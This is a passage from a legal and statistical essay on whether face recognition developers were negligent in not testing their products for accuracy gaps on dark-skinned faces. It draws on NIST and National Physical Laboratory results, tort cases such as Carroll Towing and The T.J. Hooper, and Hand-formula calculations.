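A developer who read the paper in 2013 would have learned that three respected products were less accurate on Black faces, and that choosing different training photographs could recover some of the lost accuracy. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate a probability from a few cases, puts the chance that the developer's own product had the same fault at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. This estimate assumes the three products were a fair sample of the market, which they may not have been, but it is easily high enough to justify a test.

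She would have learned much less from the paper about wrongful arrests. Klare and colleagues held the false match rate at 0.1% within each group, which in effect gives every group its own threshold. A real system uses one threshold for everybody, and the paper did not measure how many more false matches Black people would face under it. It also left out Asian and Indian people because the collection contained too few of them, so it provided no direct evidence of the risk to someone like Choudhury.

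### *Gender Shades* and the re-audit

The study that made the problem famous did not test face recognition at all. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested face analysis. They gave software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ one photograph at a time and checked whether it guessed the person's sex correctly. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted them by sex and by skin type, using a scale that dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. These were the error rates:

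| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The pattern depends on sex as well as skin tone. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. A company that checked its results by skin tone and sex separately would have seen two moderate gaps and missed how badly the software did on darker-skinned women.

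None of these figures is a false match rate or can be converted into one. The 2012 paper was much better evidence about police searches, although far fewer people had heard of it.

*Gender Shades* still gave developers of face recognition reason for concern, because it also examined the collections of photographs that researchers were using. It found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A, a benchmark for face recognition, were lighter-skinned, so a developer who relied on IJB-A had checked her product mostly on light-skinned people. After the publicity in 2018, hardly anyone in the business could claim that the question had never come up. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, describes the study as "an excavation of inadvertent negligence", which is an accusation of carelessness rather than intent.

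In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test to see whether naming the companies had made a difference. All three had released new versions within seven months, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Face++'s error rate fell from 34.5% to about 4%, while IBM's was still about 17%. The speed of these corrections is relevant to negligence because it is hard to call a precaution unreasonable if it takes only a few months. However, this evidence covers only face analysis, where a developer may need only better examples of two categories.

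The re-audit added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's software misjudged the sex of 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misjudged 22.50%, so companies outside the original test had apparently not acted on its findings. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested face analysis instead of recognition and had used an outdated version of its software. The first objection is correct, and it matters because police were using Amazon's product for recognition. But it shows only that the re-audit did not measure how well the product worked for police use, and a company that raises this objection ought to be able to produce a test that does.

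### NIST's report of December 2019

By then NIST had been publishing results by demographic group since 2017, about once a month, for the verification algorithms that companies submitted. It gave developers the data in the hope that they would fix the gap, so a company that took part could look up the gap in its own algorithm's results. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, concede that the incentive was weak, because developers mainly wanted a low overall rate of false negatives in NIST's tests.

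The 2019 report describes a much larger test than any before it. Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Each algorithm applied the same threshold to everyone, as in real use.

False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. On the good-quality application photographs, rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, slightly lower but still raised for South Asians and Central Americans, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On mugshots, rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for African Americans and Asians. Women typically had two to five times as many false positives as men. False negative rates varied much less, usually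 by a factor below three.

Black people had the lowest rate of false negatives on mugshots, which seems to contradict the 2012 finding by Klare and colleagues that commercial products missed Black people most often. The threshold probably explains part of the difference. If an algorithm gives high scores to any two photographs of Black people, a single threshold will produce more false matches among them and fewer misses. A team at the Florida Institute of Technology had found this combination in four algorithms. Giving each group its own threshold hides the extra false matches and produces extra misses instead. Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for this practice. They also warn that the mugshot result might have nothing to do with race, because the time between two photographs could differ between groups.

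The report also covered searches, which nobody had tested by demographic group before. NIST reported higher false positive rates for African American women in tests on an FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots.

Some algorithms were important exceptions. Several from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. In searches, some companies' algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. Grother and colleagues name Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as having stable rates, and NEC's algorithm was the most accurate they had tested on many measures. So by the end of 2019 a developer could not plausibly argue that accuracy required a large gap, at least for searches of good photographs.

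A defendant could point to the report's limits. NIST did not investigate why the errors occurred, did not measure skin tone and used no surveillance footage. Many of the algorithms were prototypes. Grother and colleagues also observe that nobody had formally specified how large a gap is tolerable in any use of biometrics, so a developer who had read the report would still not have known what size of gap counted as a failure.

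"Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects" (2019) says that because algorithms differ so much, "it is incumbent upon the system owner to know their algorithm", preferably by measuring its accuracy on the photographs it will actually process. A police force that bought software after 2019 without asking for accuracy figures is therefore in a weaker position than one that bought in 2012.

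### How large the gaps are now

NIST still publishes results for each algorithm. Its verification table uses a threshold that gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, and lists the false match rate for each of 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions, five age bands and two sexes. NIST reports the spread between groups in several ways. A vendor could truthfully quote any of them, but the choice affects how bad an algorithm looks. For example, if four groups had false match rates of 1, 1, 10 and 100 in a million, the worst rate would be 100 times the best, about 18 times the geometric mean and under 4 times the ordinary average.

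NIST slides from December 2025 give an example of a large gap in a recent Innovatrics algorithm, tested on good-quality portraits. At a threshold meant to give three false matches per 100,000 pairs, the algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, a rate more than 200 times as high. A buyer who had seen only the intended rate would have underestimated the risk to these women by a factor of more than 400.

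NIST's test of searches uses a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions, photographed at border crossings. The photos used to search it are better ones from visa-style applications. The reported results use a threshold at which 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high, or nearly 4% of searches, and the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

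These ratios partly reflect the makeup of the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A West African woman had fewer people in the gallery she could be confused with, so the factor of 19 understates how poorly the algorithm told West African women apart. After adjusting for these differences in number, NIST puts the false match rate for West African women at about 60 times that for Eastern European women with one algorithm, and about 4 times with another. Both algorithms are current or nearly current products, and a buyer could choose between them.

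Critics complain that NIST's photographs are much better than those in everyday use. NIST replies that gaps in false positives occur even with good pictures, and that bad pictures may make them larger or smaller depending on the algorithm. It accepts that nobody has fully worked out which. This leaves a serious lack of evidence about police searches that use frames from a security camera, as Thames Valley Police's did. Geradts's forensic work also found that ancestry affects the scores, but it supplies only a little of the missing evidence.

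*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports tests of NEC's NeoFace by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. About 400 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Mansfield later ran the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people.

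At the default threshold of 0.60, the system wrongly matched seven volunteers, and Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance between ethnic groups. At 0.56, it wrongly matched 33, of whom 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 white. Black volunteers accounted for two-thirds of these wrong matches but only 29% of the walks past the cameras, a statistically significant difference. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 where operationally possible.

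The result at 0.60 does little to show that error rates are equal across ethnic groups. Of the seven people, four were Asian, three were Black and none was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would be white is about 0.55^7, or 1.5%. This does not prove a gap, because someone who picks a comparison after seeing the results can always find something unusual. But Mansfield's own projection for a typical London watchlist of 10,000 also suggests one. At 0.60 he estimated one false match in about 4,300 searches for Black men and 4,700 for Black women, and fewer than one in 10,000 for white people of either sex. All of these rates are low, and with a small watchlist the absolute harm would be small too.

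The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm, which the Home Office has chosen for a new national search service, on photographs of the same volunteers. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) gives results at a range of thresholds, with about 180,000 custody photographs in the gallery.

| Threshold | False positives, Black | False positives, white | Correct matches, Black | Correct matches, white |
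|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 11.9% | 7.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 2010 | 6.6% | 3.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2343 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 3052 to 3981 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 7727 | 0% | 0% | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| 8640 | 0% | 0% | 85.1% | 89.7% |

In the middle range, the algorithm made no mistakes. Below that range it produced more false positives for Black people, and above that range it missed them more often. The same product can therefore show no gap or a noticeable one, depending on a setting the police control. Even where the gap in false positives was widest, the rate for Black people was less than twice the rate for white people. In the test of Cognitec's software for British police, the rate for Black people was about 137 times the rate for white people.

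There are three reasons to be cautious about the perfect score. The laboratory identified the safe range from the same photographs on which it then judged the algorithm, so a stranger in a new set of faces might score above 3052. The photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, and the laboratory says that police may have to adjust the threshold for poorer images. Finally, the test was fairly small, with about 1,080 searches for absent people that used photographs of Black volunteers. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.28%, or nearly three false candidates in every 1,000 searches. The real uncertainty is larger, because the searches used several photographs each of only 111 Black people and so were not independent.

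The laboratory also counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference, so a company could pass more easily by testing fewer people. With the threshold set at 2010, Idemia's false positive rate for Black volunteers was nearly double the rate for white volunteers, yet the difference between ethnic groups was not significant. In the NEC test, the system recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on about 90%, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051, with a cut-off of 0.05).

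Despite these reservations, the best systems are much better than the worst. In 2026, a police force that buys a product with a hundredfold gap can't reasonably claim that nothing better was available. It may have other reasons for its choice, such as cost or an existing contract, but it would have to defend them.

### How specific the foresight must be

Harm can be foreseeable at different levels of detail. A developer might have been able to expect that her product would do worse on some group, that it would do worse on dark-skinned people, or that a specific version would do worse on them. The record shows that each of these became foreseeable at a different time.

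Courts have long struggled with the same choice about how broadly to describe a foreseeable harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh, and an eight-year-old boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that this was enough. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and injured a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but ruled that an eruption was a different kind of accident, so the injured man lost. He might well have won if the judges had described the danger as "burns from hot liquid".

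A sensible way to choose the level is to ask what the precaution requires. Breaking down test results by group takes the same work whichever group the system handles worst, so a general warning is enough to give a developer a duty to do it, and the 2006 competition and the 2011 paper provided one. Collecting many more photographs of dark-skinned people is more specific and more expensive, so it is fair to expect it only from someone with reason to think that dark-skinned people are the ones at risk. That reason existed by 2012 for Black people and commercial products, while the clearest evidence of false matches of South Asians came in 2019.

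General foreseeability is too weak a basis for liability. Almost any product will do worse on some group in some respect, and a developer could have predicted that whether or not they had tested carefully. If that prediction were enough for liability, every gap would count as foreseeable, and the foreseeability view would become the view that unequal results are enough.

Requiring foresight about the particular product causes the opposite problem. Nobody can know a new version's error rates until somebody tests it, so a developer could always escape responsibility by skipping the test. Foresight at this level is better suited to showing knowledge or recklessness. If a company had NIST's figures for its own algorithm in 2018 and someone there read them, it knew about the gap, which is more than having reason to expect one.

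In the mid-2010s, neural networks replaced the older methods used by the products in the 2012 paper, and they made far fewer mistakes. A developer who supposed that the gap would disappear along with the other errors has a reasonable defence for the first year or two. But the new networks depended even more heavily on training photographs than the old methods did, and Klare and colleagues had already shown that the choice of photographs affected accuracy on Black faces. Developers therefore had good reason to test the new systems for the gap rather than assume it had gone.

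### Judging the past with hindsight

Anyone who decides in 2026 what a developer should have expected in 2013 already knows how things turned out. Once people learn that something happened, they overestimate how predictable it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested how hindsight bias affects judgments of negligence. They asked participants about a city that could pay for a precaution to protect a riverside property from flooding. One group decided in advance, as if at an administrative hearing, whether the risk justified the expense. Another group received parallel evidence as if at a trial, learned that a flood had happened, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution was worth taking, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent.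 Those who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of how likely it had been. A modified procedure meant to correct the bias in a third group made no significant difference.

The participants were not judges and their case did not involve software, but it resembles a facial recognition case in two ways. Someone had to weigh the cost of a precaution against a risk that looked modest at the time, and the person evaluating that decision has just heard about the damage. Jurors who have met a man who spent a night in jail will find it hard to imagine how unlikely his arrest seemed to an engineer choosing photographs.

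Hindsight also affects which papers we notice. Someone searching today for early warnings will quickly find the 2012 study, but a developer at the time would have seen it among many papers on other causes of error, including lighting, pose, image resolution and ageing. Phillips and colleagues noted in 2011 that researchers had tested those factors extensively but paid much less attention to demographics. A fair judge should therefore ask whether a careful developer would have found the warning, not only whether it existed.

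The best protection against hindsight bias is to rely on what people wrote before the harm occurred. The call for tests on the expected population dates from 2011, and the results for three commercial products from 2012, so nobody can dismiss either as hindsight. For a product released in 2005, the case for foreseeability is weak, because the published warnings concerned sex and age. From about 2013 it is strong enough to require a test on dark-skinned faces, though many developers would not have heard of the research. After *Gender Shades*, a developer could not believably claim to be unaware of the question of whether these systems performed worse on dark-skinned faces. By the end of December 2019, the answer was also too well known for such a claim, at least in outline. Hindsight bias is therefore a small concern in a case about software that a company first sold in 2020, where the argument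 is more likely to be about what the company did with the information.

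## What a failure to test on dark-skinned faces shows

Not testing on dark-skinned faces is evidence of negligence if the developer had reason to suspect a gap in accuracy, a test would have cost little compared with the harm it could prevent, and she could have acted on a bad result. It is weak evidence if published research gave no warning, or if no affordable test could have detected the gap. If an untested product turns out to have no gap, the omission was careless but harmed nobody.

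### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand's formula for weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states.

In January 1944 six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines. One, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

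Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that a barge will break away, the size *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand held only that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. A developer's duty also depends on the setting, so a research prototype needs much less testing than software that police will use to find suspects.

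Testing helps a developer in roughly the way the bargee would have helped the owner, by revealing a problem in time to act on it. The bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, but he would have found the hole and called for help. Hand therefore made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking and none of the damage from the collision. By the same reasoning, a developer who skips a test is responsible only for the false matches she would have prevented after seeing the result.

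### A hypothetical vendor

Suppose a vendor is about to sell search software to several police forces (all figures here are invented). Over the product's life, the forces will run 40,000 searches for dark-skinned people who are not in the gallery. Published tests of similar products suggest a 50% chance of a large gap, in which case the software would return an innocent person in 5% of those searches instead of 0.5%, or 1,800 extra false candidates. If officers arrested one in every hundred of them, there would be 18 extra wrongful arrests. At £20,000 of harm each, the loss would be £360,000.

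A test would cost £50,000, and removing the gap, if there is one, another £100,000. The burden is the cost of the test plus the expected cost of the repair:

B = £50,000 + 0.5 × £100,000 = £100,000

P × L = 0.5 × £360,000 = £180,000

The burden is smaller than the expected harm, so the vendor is negligent if it sells the software untested. The two would be equal if the chance of a gap were about 19%. The results Klare and colleagues published in 2012 suggested a chance of roughly 80% for a commercial product at that time, so skipping the test would be reasonable only if the vendor's estimate were far too high.

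The formula is less helpful to people in a small market. If the vendor sells to a single force that runs 2,000 such searches, the expected number of extra arrests is below one even if the gap exists, and the expected loss is £18,000, which is less than the cost of the test alone. The vendor could still take cheaper steps, such as recommending a higher threshold or telling the force that the product is untested. The result also depends heavily on the £20,000 figure, and there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on a night in a cell.

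### When nobody else tests

The vendor might reply that its competitors did not test on dark-skinned faces either. Hand had rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds, but the tugs' only radios belonged to the masters personally and did not work. Four other tows had already taken shelter after an earlier, milder forecast, and the master of the Montrose said he would have done the same if he had received the later one.

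Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, though good ones were cheap and fairly reliable. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. American courts still rely on the decision. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, which tracks citations of the case, lists a 2023 product case against Caterpillar.

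The decision fits face recognition better in 2019 than in 2013. Hand pointed out that there was no settled custom, because some tugs had radios and others did not, so he could side with the more careful companies. By the end of 2019 a court could have done the same, since NIST had found several companies whose false positive rates in searches hardly differed between groups. In 2013 a court would have had a much harder time finding a developer that tested by skin tone and published the results. It would have had to find the whole industry careless, which Hand said was possible but did not need to do.

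Two other American cases deal with testing more directly. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wheel that Buick had bought from a reputable supplier broke and injured a driver. New York's highest court held that a car maker could not sell the finished product without putting its parts through "ordinary and simple tests", according to Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. A vendor that builds its product around another company's neural network is in much the same position. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the court held the manufacturer to the foresight of an expert with a duty to test, according to NYU Law's *Products Liability* (2014). Under that standard, a face recognition company could hardly argue that an ordinary business would not have known what to look for.

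### How many searches a test needs

Suppose that a fraction *p* of searches for people absent from the gallery return someone. The chance that *n* independent searches all return nobody is (1 − p)^n. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one false positive must make that figure no larger than 0.05, so she needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

In the test of Cognitec's software for British police, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 9.9% for Black women and 0.04% for white people. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false positive, a developer would need to run about 53 searches using photographs of Black people, 29 using photographs of Black women, or 7,500 using photographs of white people. Had the developer run a few dozen suitable searches using photographs of different Black women, she would almost certainly have seen a false positive.

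One false positive does not prove that groups differ. If a comparison group produces none, the other group must produce about six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the other group's false positive rate is 5.5%, even a small test of about 190 searches per group would give the developer a 95% chance of finding that many.

Small gaps take far larger samples to detect. At one setting, Idemia's algorithm had false positive rates of 1.2% for Black people and 0.8% for white people. A tester needs about 9,700 independent searches per group to have an 80% chance of showing that such a difference is real. A court should therefore be slow to infer negligence from a failure to find a gap of this size, but much quicker to infer it from a failure to find a hundredfold gap.

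These numbers assume that the searches are independent, but searches using ten photographs of one person are not, because if her face resembles somebody's in the gallery, most of the photographs may produce the same false match. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) describes a test of Cognitec's system that included 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery, using photographs of 401 volunteers. The overall false positive rate was 2.7%, with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.5%. Independent searches would have given a standard error of about 0.26%, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent searches. A developer with a limited budget should recruit more people before taking more pictures of each.

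The gallery is a bigger obstacle, because the laboratory searched against about 180,000 custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, which a private developer cannot normally obtain. With a gallery of 2,000 photographs and the same mix of people, a false positive rate of 5.5% would fall to about 0.06%, and the developer would need about 4,800 searches, instead of 53, to see one false positive. She could test honestly on a small gallery, find no false positives and sell a product with a very large gap in error rates between dark-skinned and lighter-skinned faces.

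A developer can test for a difference between groups less expensively by comparing similarity scores instead of waiting for false matches. In the earlier bell-curve example, a shift of half a standard deviation in the scores between strangers raised the false match rate tenfold. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a shift, she needs only about 63 pairs of strangers from each group, or 126 people per group if nobody appears twice. The strangers in each pair should be of the same group, sex and approximate age. This is only a first check, because false matches depend on the few highest scores, which can differ between groups even when the averages do not, and because some products adjust their scores during a search. Still, the cost of a police-sized gallery does not excuse a vendor that skipped even this check.

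### Photographs a developer could use

A developer also needs labelled photographs that she may lawfully use. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a collection that Sony's AI research division built for this purpose. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The subjects agreed to the use of their pictures and can withdraw at any time. They reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns, and the collection records skin colour in six categories.

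FHIBE has been public since November 2025, so developers have since had little excuse for not doing at least a basic check. With 1,981 people, it is too small to simulate a police gallery. Its subjects are mostly centred and close to the camera, and models often did better on it than on images collected from the web, so results may be too favourable for security footage. In their own tests of face verification, Xiang and colleagues measured each subgroup at a false match rate of 0.1%, so their results, like those of the 2012 study, do not show how many more false matches one group would suffer under a single threshold. The developer would have to make that comparison herself.

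Before FHIBE, the choice of test data was worse. Of the 27 earlier collections that Xiang and colleagues examined, most came from the web, seven well-known ones were no longer available, and only four mentioned consent. One of the larger consent-based collections, Casual Conversations v2, has 5,567 people from seven countries, filmed mostly indoors and facing the camera. Xiang and colleagues write that people who wanted to check for bias could take legal or ethical risks with public collections, accept very limited ones, use private data that outsiders could not inspect, rely on copies of withdrawn collections, or not check at all.

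Building a new image collection is expensive. Sony's researchers bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, not counting the time of the 25 staff who worked on the project at various points. They discarded 5,855 images because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and later removed 3,848 more because they suspected that people had submitted pictures of someone else. They think fair pay may have attracted some of the fraud. Few small companies could afford to build such a collection, though a large vendor selling to national police forces probably could.

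Testing also carries risks for the people in the photographs. A file of faces sorted by race could help somebody build a surveillance tool, and people cannot change their faces if the photographs leak. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes how researchers often treat a Creative Commons licence, which deals with copyright, as if it were consent from the person in the picture. It praises a collection called FACES, which was small enough for its makers to get informed consent from every participant. More thorough tests, which can detect small gaps in accuracy, need large collections, and informed consent is harder to get for those.

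These losses of privacy belong in the burden *B*, even though the developer does not bear them. They are a reason to test with willing volunteers and keep the pictures secure, but they seldom justify not testing, since 126 volunteers per group are enough for a first check. Finding out why a model is less accurate for some people can also reduce the need for more pictures. Xiang and colleagues found that three verification models were less accurate for people who use "she", and traced the difference to more varied hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to changes of hair instead of collecting more pictures of women.

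Some American developers may also have worried that recording race was legally risky. Xiang (2022) warned in the *Tennessee Law Review* that discrimination law strongly favors decisions made without regard to race, while most methods of correcting bias use race or a substitute for it. Courts might therefore allow a biased algorithm but forbid correcting it. But measuring error rates, like training on a wider range of faces, involves no decision about any individual.

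### Four reasons for not testing

Two companies can leave the same gap in their test plans for very different reasons, and the reason affects how serious the fault is.

The company may not have tested on dark-skinned faces because nobody thought of it. Such an oversight reveals little about anyone's attitude, and it does not show recklessness, since nobody was aware of the risk. It is weak evidence of negligence before the warnings of 2011 and 2012 and strong evidence after the publicity of 2018. The rest of the test plan can help explain the omission. If the company tested its product on beards, glasses and six kinds of lighting but never on dark skin, the oversight is harder to excuse than if it hardly tested anything.

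Other companies had photographs of dark-skinned people, but their staff looked only at the average error rate. The 2.7% average in the Cognitec test includes a rate of 0.04% for white people and one of 9.9% for Black women. If nine-tenths of the test photographs had shown white people and the rest Black people, the average would have fallen to about 0.6%. Even separating the results by race would have understated the error rate for Black women, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4%.

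*Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (Alsayed, 2026) adds that overall accuracy can be identical for two groups that suffer different errors. In a hypothetical balanced test, one group has 1% false positives and 9% false negatives, and another has the reverse. Both score 95%, but innocent people in the second group are nine times as likely to come under suspicion. A company that already has labelled photographs can calculate each group's error rates in an afternoon. Its burden of testing is close to zero, so almost any foreseeable risk makes the omission negligent. A company whose photographs have no labels has a somewhat better excuse.

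A company that considered a test and decided against it has shown that it knew of the risk. The decision may still be reasonable if, for example, the product only unlocks phones, an independent laboratory was about to test it, or the company put off sales to the police until it had better data. Without such a reason, the company may have been reckless. The minutes of the meeting will matter a good deal, and so will the tone in which employees discuss testing, because a dismissive remark can help the claimant. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case against the machine maker Ingersoll-Rand, in which a manager testified that the company had not tested additional safety features and called such testing a "complete waste of time".

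The most serious case is a company that avoided the test because it did not want to know the result. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated the company as if it had known of the patent. A vendor would act similarly if it suspected that its system was less accurate on dark-skinned faces, commissioned an accuracy report and supplied only photographs on which it expected the system to do well.

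An instruction not to break down results by race would plainly count as a deliberate step, but it is less clear whether merely doing nothing would. A company can also organize itself so that warnings never reach anyone who could act on them. FindLaw reports that Ingersoll-Rand had no clear chain of reporting and kept the job of responding to outside information "deliberately decentralized". This could be a scheme to avoid knowledge or ordinary bad management, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

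Philosophers disagree about whether wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge. In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), David Luban distinguishes the fox, who keeps himself ignorant as cover for something he means to do anyway, from the ostrich, who cannot face the truth. Some ostriches would have stopped if they had known. A vendor that would have sold the product whatever a test found seems no better than one that knew of the gap in accuracy. A vendor that would have withdrawn the product is still at fault, but less so. How a vendor responds when somebody else publishes a test is probably the best evidence of what it would have done.

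### Whether liability discourages testing

Companies often object that if the law punishes them for gaps they know about, they will stop looking for gaps. Whether they are right depends on the rule. The table gives the hypothetical vendor's expected cost under each of three rules, counting only the 18 extra arrests and assuming that every victim with a claim wins.

| Rule | Sells without testing | Tests and repairs any gap |
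|---|---|---|
| Liable only for gaps it knew about | £0 | £100,000 |
| Negligence, where reasonable care includes testing | £180,000 | £100,000 |
| Strict liability | £180,000 | £100,000 |

The objection is correct about the first rule, under which ignorance saves the vendor £100,000. Under the other two, the vendor does better by testing. Economists have reached a similar general conclusion. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, report that Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as they should. Under negligence, he found, the result depends on how courts define care, and in particular on whether they ask if the company should have learned about its risks.

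These results assume that the company pays for its own accidents. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can weaken the incentive to test. A company that does not know whether its product is dangerous can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it tests, it may learn that the product is dangerous and have to pay more for cover or precautions. A cautious company may prefer the predictable price, and in their model it may refuse even free information. They add that insurers usually renew policies each year and can raise the premium after claims, which restores some of the incentive to test.

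The model also assumes that courts work perfectly, but someone arrested after a false match may never learn that software was involved. If only a quarter of the hypothetical victims succeed in court, the vendor's expected liability for not testing drops from £180,000 to £45,000, and the vendor saves money by not testing, even under a good rule. This seems a more serious problem than the one companies complain about, and softer liability would make it worse.

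One proposed remedy is to treat a company that deliberately avoided learning of an accuracy gap as if it had known. Where liability requires knowledge, this removes the advantage of deliberate ignorance, and it may expose the worst offenders to heavier penalties. It does not cover a company that never suspected a gap, and the claimant must prove what people at the company believed. It adds little in an ordinary negligence case, where the claimant need only show that the company should have known.

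Another option is to protect companies that test in good faith. American lending law has done so since the 1990s. A lender that runs certain tests for discrimination, such as sending trained people to pose as borrowers, can keep the results out of a lawsuit if it takes appropriate corrective action. *Liability rules and standards*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, discusses protection from liability as a possible part of AI accountability. It also reports a competing view from 23 state and territory attorneys general, who want developers to disclose the key elements of high-risk systems so that people can decide which are fair. Keeping test results secret could deprive an injured person of the best evidence.

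That conflict is less severe for face recognition than for lending, because the claimant's expert can repeat the test if the court orders the vendor to supply the software. A sensible rule could therefore protect a company's own report if the company told its customers about the gap and repaired it promptly, while still allowing independent tests of the product. Badly designed protection would do harm. Xiang describes a proposed American housing rule that would have shielded certain algorithms from disparate impact claims if they did not use race or close substitutes for it. Such a rule rewards a company for leaving race out of its algorithm, even if the company never measures the results.

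Direct evidence on how liability affects testing is thin. The 99 developers whose algorithms NIST tested for its 2019 report had accepted that it would publish their results, so fear of bad results does not deter every developer from being tested. But few of them can have expected lawsuits over the demographic results. A laboratory experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gives the objection more support. Participants chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. When they could see both payments, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, the stranger's payment was hidden unless they clicked a button to reveal it for free, and 44% did not click. When the hidden payments were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split. Nobody in the experiment faced liability, so people will sometimes avoid knowledge merely to feel better about a selfish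 choice, and protection from lawsuits would not prevent that.

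## How courts, regulators and legislatures treat a failure to test

Most legal decisions about untested software concern the organisations that use it, not the companies that build it, and few rest on negligence. Judges and regulators have instead relied on statutes that require British public bodies to consider equality, Canadian prisons to use accurate information and American companies to treat consumers fairly. None of these statutes requires proof of a discriminatory purpose, as *Feeney* does. They differ in whether anyone must first have had a reason to suspect the software, and in what a person gains by proving that nobody checked it.

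### South Wales Police and the duty to find out

In 2017 South Wales Police began a trial of cameras that scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. The software, NeoFace Watch, came from the Japanese company NEC. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. He was not on the watchlist and no officer spoke to him, but he challenged the trial in court.

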